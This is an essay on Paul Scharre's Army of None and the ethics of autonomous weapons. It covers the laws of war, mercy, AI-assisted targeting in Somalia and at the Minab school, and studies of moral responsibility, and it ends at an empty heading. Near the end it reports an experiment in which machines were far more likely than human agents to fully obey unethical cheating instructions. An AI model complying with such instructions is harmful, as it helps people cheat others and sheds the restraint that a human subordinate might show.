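# Paul Scharre's Army of None on emotion, mercy and human restraint in autonomous warfare

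## Lawful and right: the girl on the Afghan mountain

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) is about autonomous weapons, which can pick out and attack targets by themselves. Scharre is an American defense analyst and former soldier who led a reconnaissance team in the US Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion, a special operations unit, and served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. From 2008 to 2013 he worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. He then moved to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The CNAS staff profile *Paul Scharre* lists him as executive vice president.

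The book's central question is whether militaries should let machines make life-and-death decisions in war. Scharre splits it into whether this should be legal and whether it is right. CNAS, a think tank, summarizes his answer in *Army of None* (2018), its page on the book. Roughly, he thinks militaries should use the technology where it can make war more precise and humane, but should not surrender human judgment.

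In chapter 3 Scharre sorts weapons by how much a human still does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets a human has chosen. The American HARM missile steers itself onto enemy radars, but it flies for only about four and a half minutes, so a pilot has to know of a particular radar before firing. A supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while a human watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships works this way in its automatic mode, shooting at incoming missiles that might arrive too fast for the crew to respond. A fully autonomous weapon searches for, selects and engages targets with no human able to step in. Scharre's example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that also hunts radars but can fly for more than two and a half hours and cover some 500 kilometers. Whoever launches a Harpy decides to destroy any radars in an area, without knowing which ones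 are there. The Harpy differs from the HARM mainly in its freedom to search, rather than its intelligence.

Governments have not agreed on these categories. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon officials, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026) that autonomy comes in degrees and that the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is. Scharre's three grades are sufficient for this argument, which depends on whether a person can look at the target before the weapon fires. The top grade is no longer confined to radar-hunting weapons. Rosenquist's *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report on a Russian drone that hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. Its operators had sent it toward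 the area, and its onboard software reportedly picked the object to strike.

### The mountain, spring 2004

Scharre tells the story in the book's introduction. His sniper team climbed all night with 120-pound packs to a mountaintop on the Afghan side of the border with Pakistan, to watch routes they suspected Taliban fighters were using. At dawn they hid behind a rock outcropping, but it was too low and a farmer saw their heads. They stayed and kept counting the traffic in the valley.

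The soldiers expected fighters to come up after them, but a girl of five or six came instead, with two goats. She walked a long, slow loop around the team and kept glancing over, and nobody believed she was only herding goats. The soldiers heard chirping and assumed she was whistling to the animals. They realized only later that she was carrying a radio and had been reporting their position.

She left, and Taliban fighters arrived soon after, moving up a draw that they thought hid them. The Rangers saw them first. Some of the Taliban died in the firefight and the rest ran, but the noise brought out the whole village. The crowd below kept growing and looked unfriendly. The team could not have held it off, so Scharre radioed for extraction.

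Back at the safe house, the team discussed what they would do differently. In a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, Scharre said that next time they might grab a civilian who wandered up and search the person for a radio, to find out whether the enemy had already located the team or they had a couple of hours. Shooting the girl never came up. Nobody cited the laws of war or a moral principle, and Scharre writes in the book that "No one needed to appeal to empathy."

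In Scharre's account, nobody on the team considered killing the girl, though readers often read the story as being about a soldier who takes pity on a child. A machine could therefore spare her without feeling pity, but its designers would have to deliberately exclude some lawful actions from its options.

### The argument and its first premise

Laid out in steps, Scharre's reasoning goes like this:

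1. The girl was a lawful target.
2. Killing her would have been wrong.
3. A machine programmed to kill lawful targets would have killed her.
4. So a machine that attacks only lawful targets can still do wrong, and legal compliance is not enough.

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, govern whom soldiers may attack and how. Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. Under the rule of proportionality, they may attack a lawful target even if civilians may die, as long as the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military gain. Weapons must not cause suffering that serves no military purpose. None of these rules sets a minimum age for a target.

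Under both Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they "take a direct part in hostilities". The treaties don't define that phrase. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) is the fullest attempt to do so. It was written by Nils Melzer, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of this law, and it sets three tests. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, in one step, or be an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. And its purpose must be to help one side against the other.

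The girl seems to clearly meet those tests. Melzer counts passing on tactical targeting information as the required kind of harm, and he thinks a lookout in an ambush is certainly taking a direct part. One of his footnotes describes a similar case, in which a civilian woman repeatedly peeked into a building to show attackers where troops had taken cover. The girl's age does not change this, because the tests concern the act and not the maturity or willingness of the person doing it.

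Still, Scharre is legally imprecise when he calls her a combatant. A combatant belongs to a party's armed forces, and the enemy may shoot him even while he sleeps. The girl was a civilian who had lost her protection only while she was scouting. If the Rangers had met her the next morning with the same goats and no radio, they could not lawfully have attacked her. If an autonomous weapon still classified her as a combatant and attacked her then, the attack would be a war crime.

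There is also the matter of what the team knew. They worked out the radio afterwards. While she was circling them they had a bad feeling and a child who stared, and the law tells soldiers to presume, when in doubt, that a civilian is protected. "It would have been legal" is easier to say with hindsight than it would have been behind that rock. (A machine with a good radio detector might have had less doubt than the Rangers did, in which case its better sensors would have counted against her.)

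The bigger legal dispute is over how much force soldiers may use once someone is a lawful target. In the ninth section of the guidance, Melzer argues that even then, necessity and humanity limit soldiers to the force the situation requires. He gives the example of an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who is radioing or phoning targeting information to an attacking air force. If the soldiers' own side firmly controls the area, he says, they may well be able to capture the man without extra risk. The Rangers controlled nothing beyond their outcropping. But seizing a six-year-old takes little control, the village already knew where they were, and searching civilians was what they decided to do next time. By Melzer's standard, killing her would probably have been unlawful.

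Many military lawyers reject that standard. The guidance is not binding and, according to its foreword, represents only the ICRC's view. Michael Schmitt writes in *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* that about forty experts took part in the project, which ended so contentiously that a number of them asked the ICRC to remove their names. W. Hays Parks, a longtime law-of-war lawyer at the Pentagon, called the ninth section "legally incorrect" in the title of his reply. The critics argue that the specific rules already balance necessity and humanity, and that soldiers have no further duty to try to capture a lawful target first.

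The first premise therefore holds if the critics are right and probably fails if Melzer is. If the law does forbid killing the girl, it does so by allowing no more force than the situation requires, and somebody has to apply that standard on the spot to a child, a radio and an angry village. Scharre's complaint would then change from "obeying the law is not enough" to "obeying the law takes judgment", but a weapon built around a list of permitted targets would fail either way.

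### Wrong, and would the machine have fired?

Few people would dispute that shooting her would have been wrong. Scharre gave his reasons in a Carnegie Council talk: she knew no better, someone had pressed her into it, and she did not want to be part of the war. Killing her would also have gained the team very little, even though her report brought armed men up the mountain and might have led to the deaths of several Rangers. The farmer had already seen the team, and a rifle shot would have roused the village just as the later firefight did. Scharre says that war forces awful choices on soldiers and that this was not one of them. The second premise is therefore safe, but the story gives little guidance for cases where restraint would have serious consequences.

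The third premise is weaker, and its wording has changed over time. In the book, the machine is programmed to kill lawful enemy combatants, and it would have fired if it had recognized what she was doing. In later tellings, it is programmed to obey the laws of war, or, in Freethink's *Should war robots have "license to kill?"*, to "comply perfectly" with them, and Scharre says that this machine would have killed her too. That doesn't follow. The laws of war allow soldiers to attack certain people but don't require them to attack everyone in that category, so a machine that let her walk home would also have complied perfectly. The danger comes from an instruction to attack everyone the law doesn't protect, which a commander or programmer would have to give.

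In 2018, Scharre had in mind software that follows explicit instructions and reads context badly. Today's large language models are much better at context, and most would very likely advise against shooting if given this story. That weakens any claim that no software could distinguish what is lawful from what is right, but it matters less for actual weapons. Horowitz and Kahn note that software on board a weapon needs narrow, tightly bounded functions, and they do not yet see what a large language model would add there.

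### "Never fire on children"

If a machine would have shot the girl, the natural reply to Scharre is to give it a rule against shooting children. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block a weapon from any unlawful or unethical attack, and it could easily include this rule. The rule would have worked on the mountain, because nobody mistakes a girl of five for a grown man at that range. A weapon that held its fire would have done what the Rangers did, so the story does not prove that a machine could not have spared her.

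Scharre's objection applies to rules in general. In a lecture covered by Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, he asked how anyone would even begin to write them down ahead of time. In chapter 15 of the book, where he discusses advanced AI rather than weapons, he doubts that any set of rules, followed rigidly and blindly, would avoid harmful outcomes. An objection that broad is hard to assess, so it helps to try the rule on other people who might have come up the mountain.

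Suppose the next visitor is a boy of fifteen with a rifle, and he is shooting. Under the rule as written, the weapon would not fire, and he could kill the soldiers it is there to protect. Most people would want an exception for a child who poses an immediate deadly threat. The exception still spares the girl, but now the software must recognize an immediate threat. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a child crouching by a road who might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. The child should be left alone in the first two cases and needs a medic in the third, but in the fourth may be about to kill a truckload of people. Deciding whether the child is a threat still requires the judgment that Scharre worries about.

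A weapon would also have to judge age, which it can only estimate. Suppose its estimates are usually within four years of the truth. With a cutoff at eighteen, it will take some sixteen-year-olds for twenty and fire on them. Raising the cutoff to twenty-two would protect nearly all the children, but also many of the enemy's adult fighters, who tend to be young. Dusk, distance or a blanket around the shoulders would make the estimates less accurate. Soldiers misjudge age too, and machines may eventually judge it better than they can. But someone still has to decide how many adult fighters the weapon should spare to avoid killing one child, and will do so away from the battlefield, long before anyone knows which child is at risk.

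The last problem is that the enemy adapts. If a weapon never fires on children, insurgents have a reason to use them as scouts and porters, and the rule puts more children on the battlefield. Human soldiers had already faced this problem, since whoever sent the small girl up that slope was presumably counting on American soldiers not to shoot her. But by that evening the Rangers had a new plan to search the next civilian, which dealt with the trick and hurt no one. An armed drone can't search anyone. It can only fire or hold its fire, and every copy will have the same weakness until someone rewrites the software. In chapter 16 of the book, the philosopher Robert Sparrow raises the same problem about surrender, arguing that troops who learn which gesture makes the weapon hold its fire will use it and keep fighting.

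Adding rules still helps, because each one protects the people it describes. But someone could write "never fire on children" only after thinking of a case like the girl's, while the Rangers had no briefing on little girls with goats and didn't need one. A designer who distrusts his own foresight could instead refuse to build any autonomous weapon that targets people, a rule that holds up much better. A Harpy, which searches for radars, would have flown over the girl. Scharre's argument is therefore strong against weapons that target people, but much less so against the ones he uses to illustrate full autonomy.

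### How far one story goes

If the critics read the law correctly, the girl's case is a counterexample to the claim that every lawful attack is morally acceptable. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and this one would do so even if Scharre had invented it.

A single case can't show how often soldiers in that position hold their fire, and this one comes from a member of a team that did. Another Ranger, Ramos, describes a decision to fire that went wrong. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost, radio intercepts and reports from snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions in those reports might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a human to make the decision to kill.

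His own story doesn't establish that, any more than Scharre's establishes that soldiers are generally merciful. Both involve well-trained men under pressure, whose judgment went right in one case and badly wrong in the other. Choosing between soldiers and a particular machine on their record would require knowing how each does across hundreds of such encounters, including those that nobody came home to write about.

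## Mercy and emotion weighed against machine precision

In chapter 17, Scharre divides the moral debate into consequentialist arguments, which are based on an act's results, and deontological arguments, which are based on rules or duties that apply whatever the results. Comparing soldiers and machines on their records is a consequentialist argument. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same weapon. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a consequentialist would have a strong reason to use it. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, told Scharre that letting machines kill people could still be wrong, just as torture is wrong even if the prisoner knows where a bomb is.

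Scharre discusses mercy mainly as a matter of results. His worry is that machines would kill people whom a soldier would have let live.

### Naked soldiers

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer collected cases of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not shoot. The enemy was usually alone and doing something ordinary, like taking a bath or smoking a cigarette. The laws of war allowed the shot, but the soldier had come to see the enemy as a person rather than a target. Walzer calls these "naked soldier" moments. In Scharre's view, a fully autonomous weapon would kill all of these men, because no human would be looking at them through the sights.

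A programmer could write a rule to spare bathers, much like the rule about children, but few armies would want it. In one of Walzer's cases, a sergeant told off his men for letting an enemy wander across a field, because the man could now report their position. In another, a sniper who couldn't bring himself to shoot a bathing soldier handed the rifle to a comrade, who killed the bather. The soldiers who held back acted against their own side's interests, and a weapon has only the restraint its owners choose to give it. Scharre's claim that a machine would spare none of these enemies therefore depends more on what armies want than on the limits of software.

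Scharre also reports an argument against mercy. At a meeting at West Point, he raised his concern with an Army colonel, who told him about an encounter in Baghdad. The colonel's soldiers had almost stumbled into a group of insurgents, who were badly outnumbered and had no cover. The insurgents threw down their weapons and ran, and the soldiers let them go. The colonel was furious because the insurgents had not surrendered and could come back to fight, and he said an autonomous weapon would have fired.

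He is right that the law protects enemies who surrender but not those who are merely running away. Still, a man who throws down his rifle looks a lot like someone surrendering, and the soldiers had very little time to decide. Scharre does not report whether any of those insurgents fought again, so we can only guess what harm, if any, came from letting them go.

William Tecumseh Sherman, the Union general whose army wrecked the South's railroads and crops in 1864, made a broader argument about cruelty in war: "The crueler it is, the sooner it will be over." If he was right, mercy could lose more lives than it saves. Scharre leaves the question open. He thinks merciless machines might increase suffering, reduce it, or make wars more brutal but shorter. As a general rule, though, Sherman's claim would also justify shooting prisoners, and enemies who expect no mercy have good reason to keep fighting.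 His march is also weak evidence for killing bathing soldiers, since it mainly destroyed property.

Scharre himself warns against making too much of mercy. He writes that moments of mercy are exceptions, and very few compared with the engagements in which soldiers do fire. This is important to the consequentialist argument because even a modest improvement in accuracy could then save more people than mercy does.

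### The case for machines

Fear, anger and revenge also lead soldiers to kill people they shouldn't. In 2006 and 2007 the US military included questions about ethics in mental health surveys of its deployed troops. Over a third of junior enlisted soldiers thought torture should be allowed to get important information about insurgents. Fewer than half of the troops said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Around 5 percent said they had hit or kicked noncombatants unnecessarily.

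Scharre cautions that these answers are not evidence of actual war crimes. Most of them concern attitudes, and the 5 percent figure relies on soldiers admitting misconduct, so the real number may be higher. The military stopped asking about ethics in these surveys after 2007, which makes it hard to know whether anything improved. The surveys are a slightly odd argument for autonomous weapons, since an armed drone does not replace the soldier who guards or interrogates prisoners.

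Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks people put far too much faith in soldiers. If robots can behave better, he argues, there is a moral imperative to use them to save civilians. He outlined his ethical governor in a 2008 report for the US Army Research Office. When the weapon's other software proposes an attack, the governor allows it only if the mission's orders call for it and no rule drawn from those orders or the laws of war forbids it. Arkin says this check has to happen inside the weapon because it depends on the situation at the moment of firing.

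The governor can only veto attacks, and it relies on people or other software to describe the scene. If they label a farmer as a fighter, the governor will apply the rules for fighters to him. It would also do little about rulers who target civilians on purpose, since they would have no reason to install it.

Arkin also has a more modest idea, a "software safety" on a soldier's rifle that would warn him before he committed a crime. He compares it to a lieutenant who, in a story Arkin heard third-hand, stopped a Marine about to commit an atrocity by telling him that Marines don't do that. Arkin admits that a moment of doubt could get a soldier killed. But the software safety avoids much of the trade-off between mercy and precision, because the soldier can still decide not to shoot.

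Despite all this, Arkin supports a moratorium on developing autonomous weapons. He thinks the technology is moving faster than anyone can regulate it, and he wants time to learn what militaries would gain and lose. He says he can't support a ban, which could stop that research, until someone shows that these weapons could never save noncombatants. The one ban he might accept would cover weapons that teach themselves, unsupervised in the field, to attack new types of target. Arkin told Scharre he wasn't sure militaries would hold back from using autonomous weapons once they had them, and Jody Williams, who shared a Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against land mines, has no doubt that they would use them.

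The best precedent for his optimism is the guided bomb. In the Second World War, a typical bomb had an even chance of landing inside a circle 1.25 miles across. Bombers had to drop more than 9,000 of them, over some 3,000 sorties, for a 90 percent chance of destroying an average-sized target. Some guided weapons now land within five feet of where they are aimed. The US military wanted them because they destroyed targets more efficiently, and the drop in civilian deaths was a side effect. Public expectations then rose so far that Human Rights Watch has argued that firing indiscriminate rockets into populated areas violates the laws of war.

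But guidance only helps a bomb hit a target that a person has chosen. An autonomous weapon also has to choose the target, and accuracy to within five feet doesn't help if it chooses badly.

### An example with invented numbers

Nobody has published the data needed to compare soldiers with autonomous weapons directly, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose in every 1,000 engagements soldiers wrongly kill 30 people and spare 5 lawful targets out of mercy, while a machine wrongly kills 20 people and spares nobody. Switching to the machine would prevent 10 wrongful deaths but kill 5 lawful targets whom soldiers would have spared.

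The table adds the 5 enemies whom soldiers would have spared to the machine's wrongful killings, giving their lives three different weights. The soldiers' total is always 30, and a lower total is better. If every life counts the same, the machine's total is 5 lower. The soldiers do better only if an enemy fighter's life counts for more than twice an innocent person's, which hardly anyone believes. The result is less secure if the machine is only slightly more accurate than the soldiers.

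| Wrongful killings by the machine | Enemy's life counts for nothing | Enemy's life counts half | Enemy's life counts fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 (machine better) | 22.5 (machine better) | 25 (machine better) |
| 27 | 27 (machine better) | 29.5 (machine barely better) | 32 (soldiers better) |
| 32 | 32 (soldiers better) | 34.5 (soldiers better) | 37 (soldiers better) |

The error rate alone decides the comparison at 20 or 32 wrongful killings, but at 27 the answer depends on how much an enemy's life is worth. The colonel would probably object that even the first column overvalues mercy, since a spared insurgent may go on to kill someone. If the 5 who were spared later killed an average of one person each, sparing them would save no lives overall.

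The number of engagements also matters. If the machine made attacking so quick and cheap that an army fought 2,000 engagements instead of 1,000, the machine would wrongly kill 40 people, compared with the soldiers' 30, despite its lower error rate.

Someone who thinks machine killing is wrong in itself will not accept this arithmetic. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor, told Scharre that militaries would then have to tell some victims of human targeting, 10 people in the first version of the example, that they died for the sake of human dignity. Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who called for moratoria on these weapons while serving as a UN investigator, accepted that this was a real problem and said he didn't know the answer.

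### Atrocity without anger

A machine might commit fewer wrongful killings because it feels no rage or fear. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, agree that passion drives many atrocities, but they argue that killing without passion also has a terrible record. In the Second Boer War, British forces swept the country in systematic drives, measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and cleared out women and children along with the guerrillas. The SS sorted concentration camp prisoners with colored triangles. In Vietnam, American commanders judged progress by body count, which encouraged troops to treat anyone in the loose clothes they called "black pajamas" as a possible enemy.

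Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons share a method with the Nazi genocide, though they say the two are not morally equivalent. In both, an organization puts people into a fixed category and then kills by category, overlooking anything that might show a particular person doesn't belong there. They argue that AI weapons work this way by design, since the software learns patterns from labeled examples and then estimates how likely someone is to fit the pattern for "enemy".

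Their closest case is the American drone program. The government first justified the strikes as aimed at confirmed terrorists "at the highest level", but the standard slipped as killing became routine. Barack Obama later said the machinery had become too easy to use, and he had to bring in reforms to remind everyone "this isn't target practice".

The best reply is that people did all of this. Soldiers in Vietnam had ordinary human feelings, and too often those feelings didn't stop them. Their superiors gave them an incentive to stretch the category, and they did. Software could use a narrower one, and it would have no career at stake when an officer wanted a higher count. Renic and Schwarz discuss two defenders of autonomous weapons, Deane Baker and Kevin Jon Heller, who similarly argue that such weapons only carry out what humans intend or program. Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete,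 because people train modern AI on data and can't fully predict what it will do.

Their history refutes the idea that removing emotion removes atrocity. It can't show that machines would do worse than soldiers within the same system, since the killers in it were all human. More worrying, the kind of institution that rewarded body counts would also decide what level of confidence a weapon needs before it fires, and it could lower that threshold for every weapon at once without having to persuade any soldiers.

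### Civilian harm where AI helped choose targets

The recent evidence mostly concerns software that helps people choose targets. The best-known example is Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to spot people and vehicles in drone footage and other data. Humans still decide whether to attack, so Maven's record is direct evidence about whether AI makes targeting more accurate, but only indirect evidence about fully autonomous weapons.

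*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. The investigation drew on records of US strikes in Somalia kept by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79.

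That is about 0.39 deaths per strike before Maven and 0.52 after. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and 19 reflect deadlier ones. Neither change can be attributed to AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration had loosened rules that required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and had let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Palantir, the company behind Maven's main software, says its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the Somali figures don't support that.

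Shabibi also describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were laborers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Detecting a vehicle is much easier than identifying the people in it, and if Barakat was telling the truth, better detection led to the deaths of two innocent men.

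The worst recent case is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. AP (2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli war against Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school and counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

AI's general role in that campaign is well established. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. AI's role at Minab is less certain. The Washington Post (2026) reported that an initial inquiry pointed to a US strike, probably caused by an intelligence error on the target list. Air Force Times, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reported that the school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary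 Guard naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the military's internal review said that Maven recommended the school for attack on the first day. They also said that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that some staff trusted the recommendations too much. Albergotti's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) blamed people.

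Both accounts could be right, since people would have had to leave the record uncorrected and approve the strike even if Maven recommended it. Some also speculated early on that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was involved. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, though it works with Maven to identify points of interest. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

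If Bloomberg's sources are right, an ethical governor would not have helped at Minab, because it would have checked the same outdated record and found a military facility. Mercy was unlikely to prevent the strike either, since whoever approved it was working from a list and probably never saw a child. Someone needed to check whether the record was still accurate. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

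Software might be good at that kind of checking. The school had its own website, so a program that compared the target list with public information could plausibly have caught the mistake. So could the military's civilian-harm specialists, but according to Bloomberg they never assessed the school site, partly because of staff cuts. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

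## Distance from killing and the burden of responsibility

Whoever approved the strike on the Minab school probably never saw the people it killed. Scharre thinks this kind of distance makes killing easier, and in chapter 17 he argues that autonomous weapons would increase the distance. People are reluctant to kill, he says, but less so when they can't see the victim or when they share responsibility with others. Someone who launches a fully autonomous weapon doesn't choose or see the particular people it will attack. He can tell himself that the weapon did the killing, so he may feel less responsible and hold back less.

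Commanders who found it easier to order attacks might order more of them, so the worry extends beyond the few enemies spared in "naked soldier" moments.

### Reluctance to kill

Scharre takes the psychology from *On Killing* by Dave Grossman, a former US Army psychologist. Grossman relied on S. L. A. Marshall, an Army historian who interviewed American soldiers coming off the front lines in the Second World War. Marshall reported that only 15 to 20 percent of riflemen fired at the enemy, while the rest fired high or didn't fire. For machine-gun crews the figure was nearly 100 percent, and Grossman thought this was because a crew can divide up the guilt, since one man only feeds in the ammunition and the gunner only aims where the spotter tells him to. After the war the Army began training soldiers on human-shaped pop-up targets, and by Vietnam firing rates had reached 90 to 95 percent.

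Historians have good reasons to distrust Marshall's number. In 1988 Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks showed no sign of the statistics he would have needed, and that an officer who had accompanied him on interviews didn't remember him asking who had fired. Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers completed during the same war and found little evidence that their men were unwilling to shoot. Scharre repeats the figures without mentioning the dispute.

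Even an accurate count wouldn't show why the riflemen held their fire. Many may have seen nobody to shoot at, or not wanted to give away their position. The machine-gun crews' firing also has more than one possible explanation. Scharre mentions in an endnote that, according to Grossman, crew members also fired because their teammates would notice at once if they didn't. Someone launching an autonomous weapon alone wouldn't face that pressure. And if the Vietnam figures are right, training had already overcome most of the reluctance to fire, so there is less left for automation to erode.

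The effects of distance and shared responsibility have better support elsewhere. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a man what they believed were electric shocks. Nearly two-thirds went up to the maximum when the man was in another room, but only 30 percent did when they had to force his hand onto the shock plate. When someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer only helped, 37 out of 40 continued to the end. Some volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake, and people may behave differently in war than in a laboratory. Still, these results fit Scharre's argument and don't depend on Marshall's work.

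Being close to the victim doesn't guarantee restraint, as Scharre's own example of the Rwandan genocide shows, and soldiers sometimes hold back without seeing a person. French, in *War and Technology*, recounts how Michael Campbell, a US Marine colonel in Somalia, was ordered to destroy three enemy tanks beside a poor civilian community. As his unit approached, the tanks' turrets turned toward it. His superiors and his own men urged him to fire, but something made him hesitate. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. Scharre writes in an endnote that moments of mercy don't seem to arise when soldiers target objects such as tanks. Campbell's hesitation wasn't quite mercy, because he didn't know whom he was sparing, but it did protect the children inside.

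### Moral buffers

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy F-18 pilot, studies how people work with automation. In a 2004 article she argued that automation can create a "moral buffer" that lets people feel less responsible for what they do through a machine. She thought the way a weapon presents its target makes a difference. She found dropping a laser-guided weapon on a building more palatable than using the older Walleye bomb, because the pilot sees only the building, whereas the Walleye sent back live television pictures that might show people in the seconds before they died.

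She also criticized a planning tool for missile strikes that used a cartoon puppy from Microsoft Excel to communicate with its user, because she thought the cheerful graphic strengthened the buffer. Her more serious example was the Patriot air defense system, which shot down an American F-18 in Iraq in 2003. She argued that the Army's decision to run it in a supervised autonomous mode may have contributed to the shootdown, because operators who let a system fire by itself can blame the computer for its mistakes. She preferred a semi-autonomous mode, in which someone has to take a positive action before the weapon fires.

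Scharre admits that better design doesn't solve the problem, since a human was in the loop when a Patriot shot down another friendly aircraft. He also describes a later experiment in which Cummings's team drove a van that pedestrians believed was driving itself. People stepped in front of it more carelessly, assuming it would stop. The experiment shows that people change their behavior when they think a machine is in charge, but it didn't test whether they would feel less guilt about hurting someone else, because the pedestrians were trusting the machine with their own safety.

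### Drone crews

Drone crews are a useful test of the effect of distance because they may be thousands of miles from the people they kill and still see them clearly. A crew can watch a man for days or weeks, learn his routine, and then see his relatives collect the body. Scharre cites reports of post-traumatic stress among these crews, including a 2013 *New York Times* article whose headline said they get stress disorders much as people in combat do. Long shifts and isolation may account for some of this stress, but the reports suggest that physical distance matters less than what the operator sees, which fits Cummings's comparison of the two bombs.

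An autonomous weapon that picked its own targets would remove this view unless its designers kept a camera feed and someone watched it. Its operator would be more like a Second World War bombardier, who looked down at a bridge or a factory and saw no people.

However, crews can be traumatized without having shown restraint, and most of those who report trauma had carried out the strikes. The standard for American drone strikes still loosened while crews were watching their targets this closely, and the crews' feelings didn't stop the people above them from approving more strikes.

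### What the experiments found

Recent experiments on whether people feel less responsible when AI is involved have produced mixed results. In the one closest to war, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack despite a risk to civilians. Advice from an AI influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they had an AI, whether it was aggressive or cautious. That complicates Scharre's argument, because a cautious AI could presumably reduce both their sense of responsibility and the number of attacks. However, an indirect measure of their sense of control over their actions rose in the difficult cases.

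AI that only helps people see may have less influence. In 2024, Australian researchers tested simulated decisions about whether to shoot, with and without software that analyzes camera images. According to *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, the software made no significant difference in simple situations where people trusted their own eyes.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much choice people need to feel responsible. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software let each person choose from all six possible actions, or from only four, two or one of them. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with only one action available felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The one-action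 group didn't hold the software's developer more responsible, so some of the responsibility seems to have disappeared rather than moved.

This raises a problem for Cummings's preferred design, because an operator who can only approve the machine's suggested target takes a positive action but may not feel that the decision was his. All participants in the drone experiment could also reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

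In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite of a moral buffer. Across four studies, about 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. They held a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined being that human themselves. The effect seems to occur because people saw the AI as having little autonomy. If they see a weapon that searches for its own targets as much more autonomous than lending software, the effect could shrink or reverse.

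The drone and bank studies are compatible if people feel responsible for what they think they control. Someone who launches a Harpy still chooses the area, the time and whether to launch, and so could feel responsible for a good deal.

Scharre's argument concerns conduct as well as feelings, and a few studies look at conduct. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) let people delegate tasks in which cheating paid. Participants asked for more cheating when they could give the machine a general goal without spelling out what it should do. They didn't always request more cheating from machines than from human agents, but the machines were far more likely to obey fully unethical instructions. In a money-splitting experiment, *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who chose to involve an AI gave the other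 person less. Existing stinginess probably doesn't explain this, because generous people were more likely to involve the AI.

Nobody in these experiments killed anyone or feared for their life, and the bank and drone-delivery participants weren't selected for military experience. In the two military studies, a person still made each decision, so neither tested a fully autonomous weapon. The cheating result probably transfers best to autonomous weapons, because it doesn't depend on guilt. A commander who tells a weapon to clear an area is giving it a general goal, and he no longer has a subordinate who might refuse.

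### The victim's dignity

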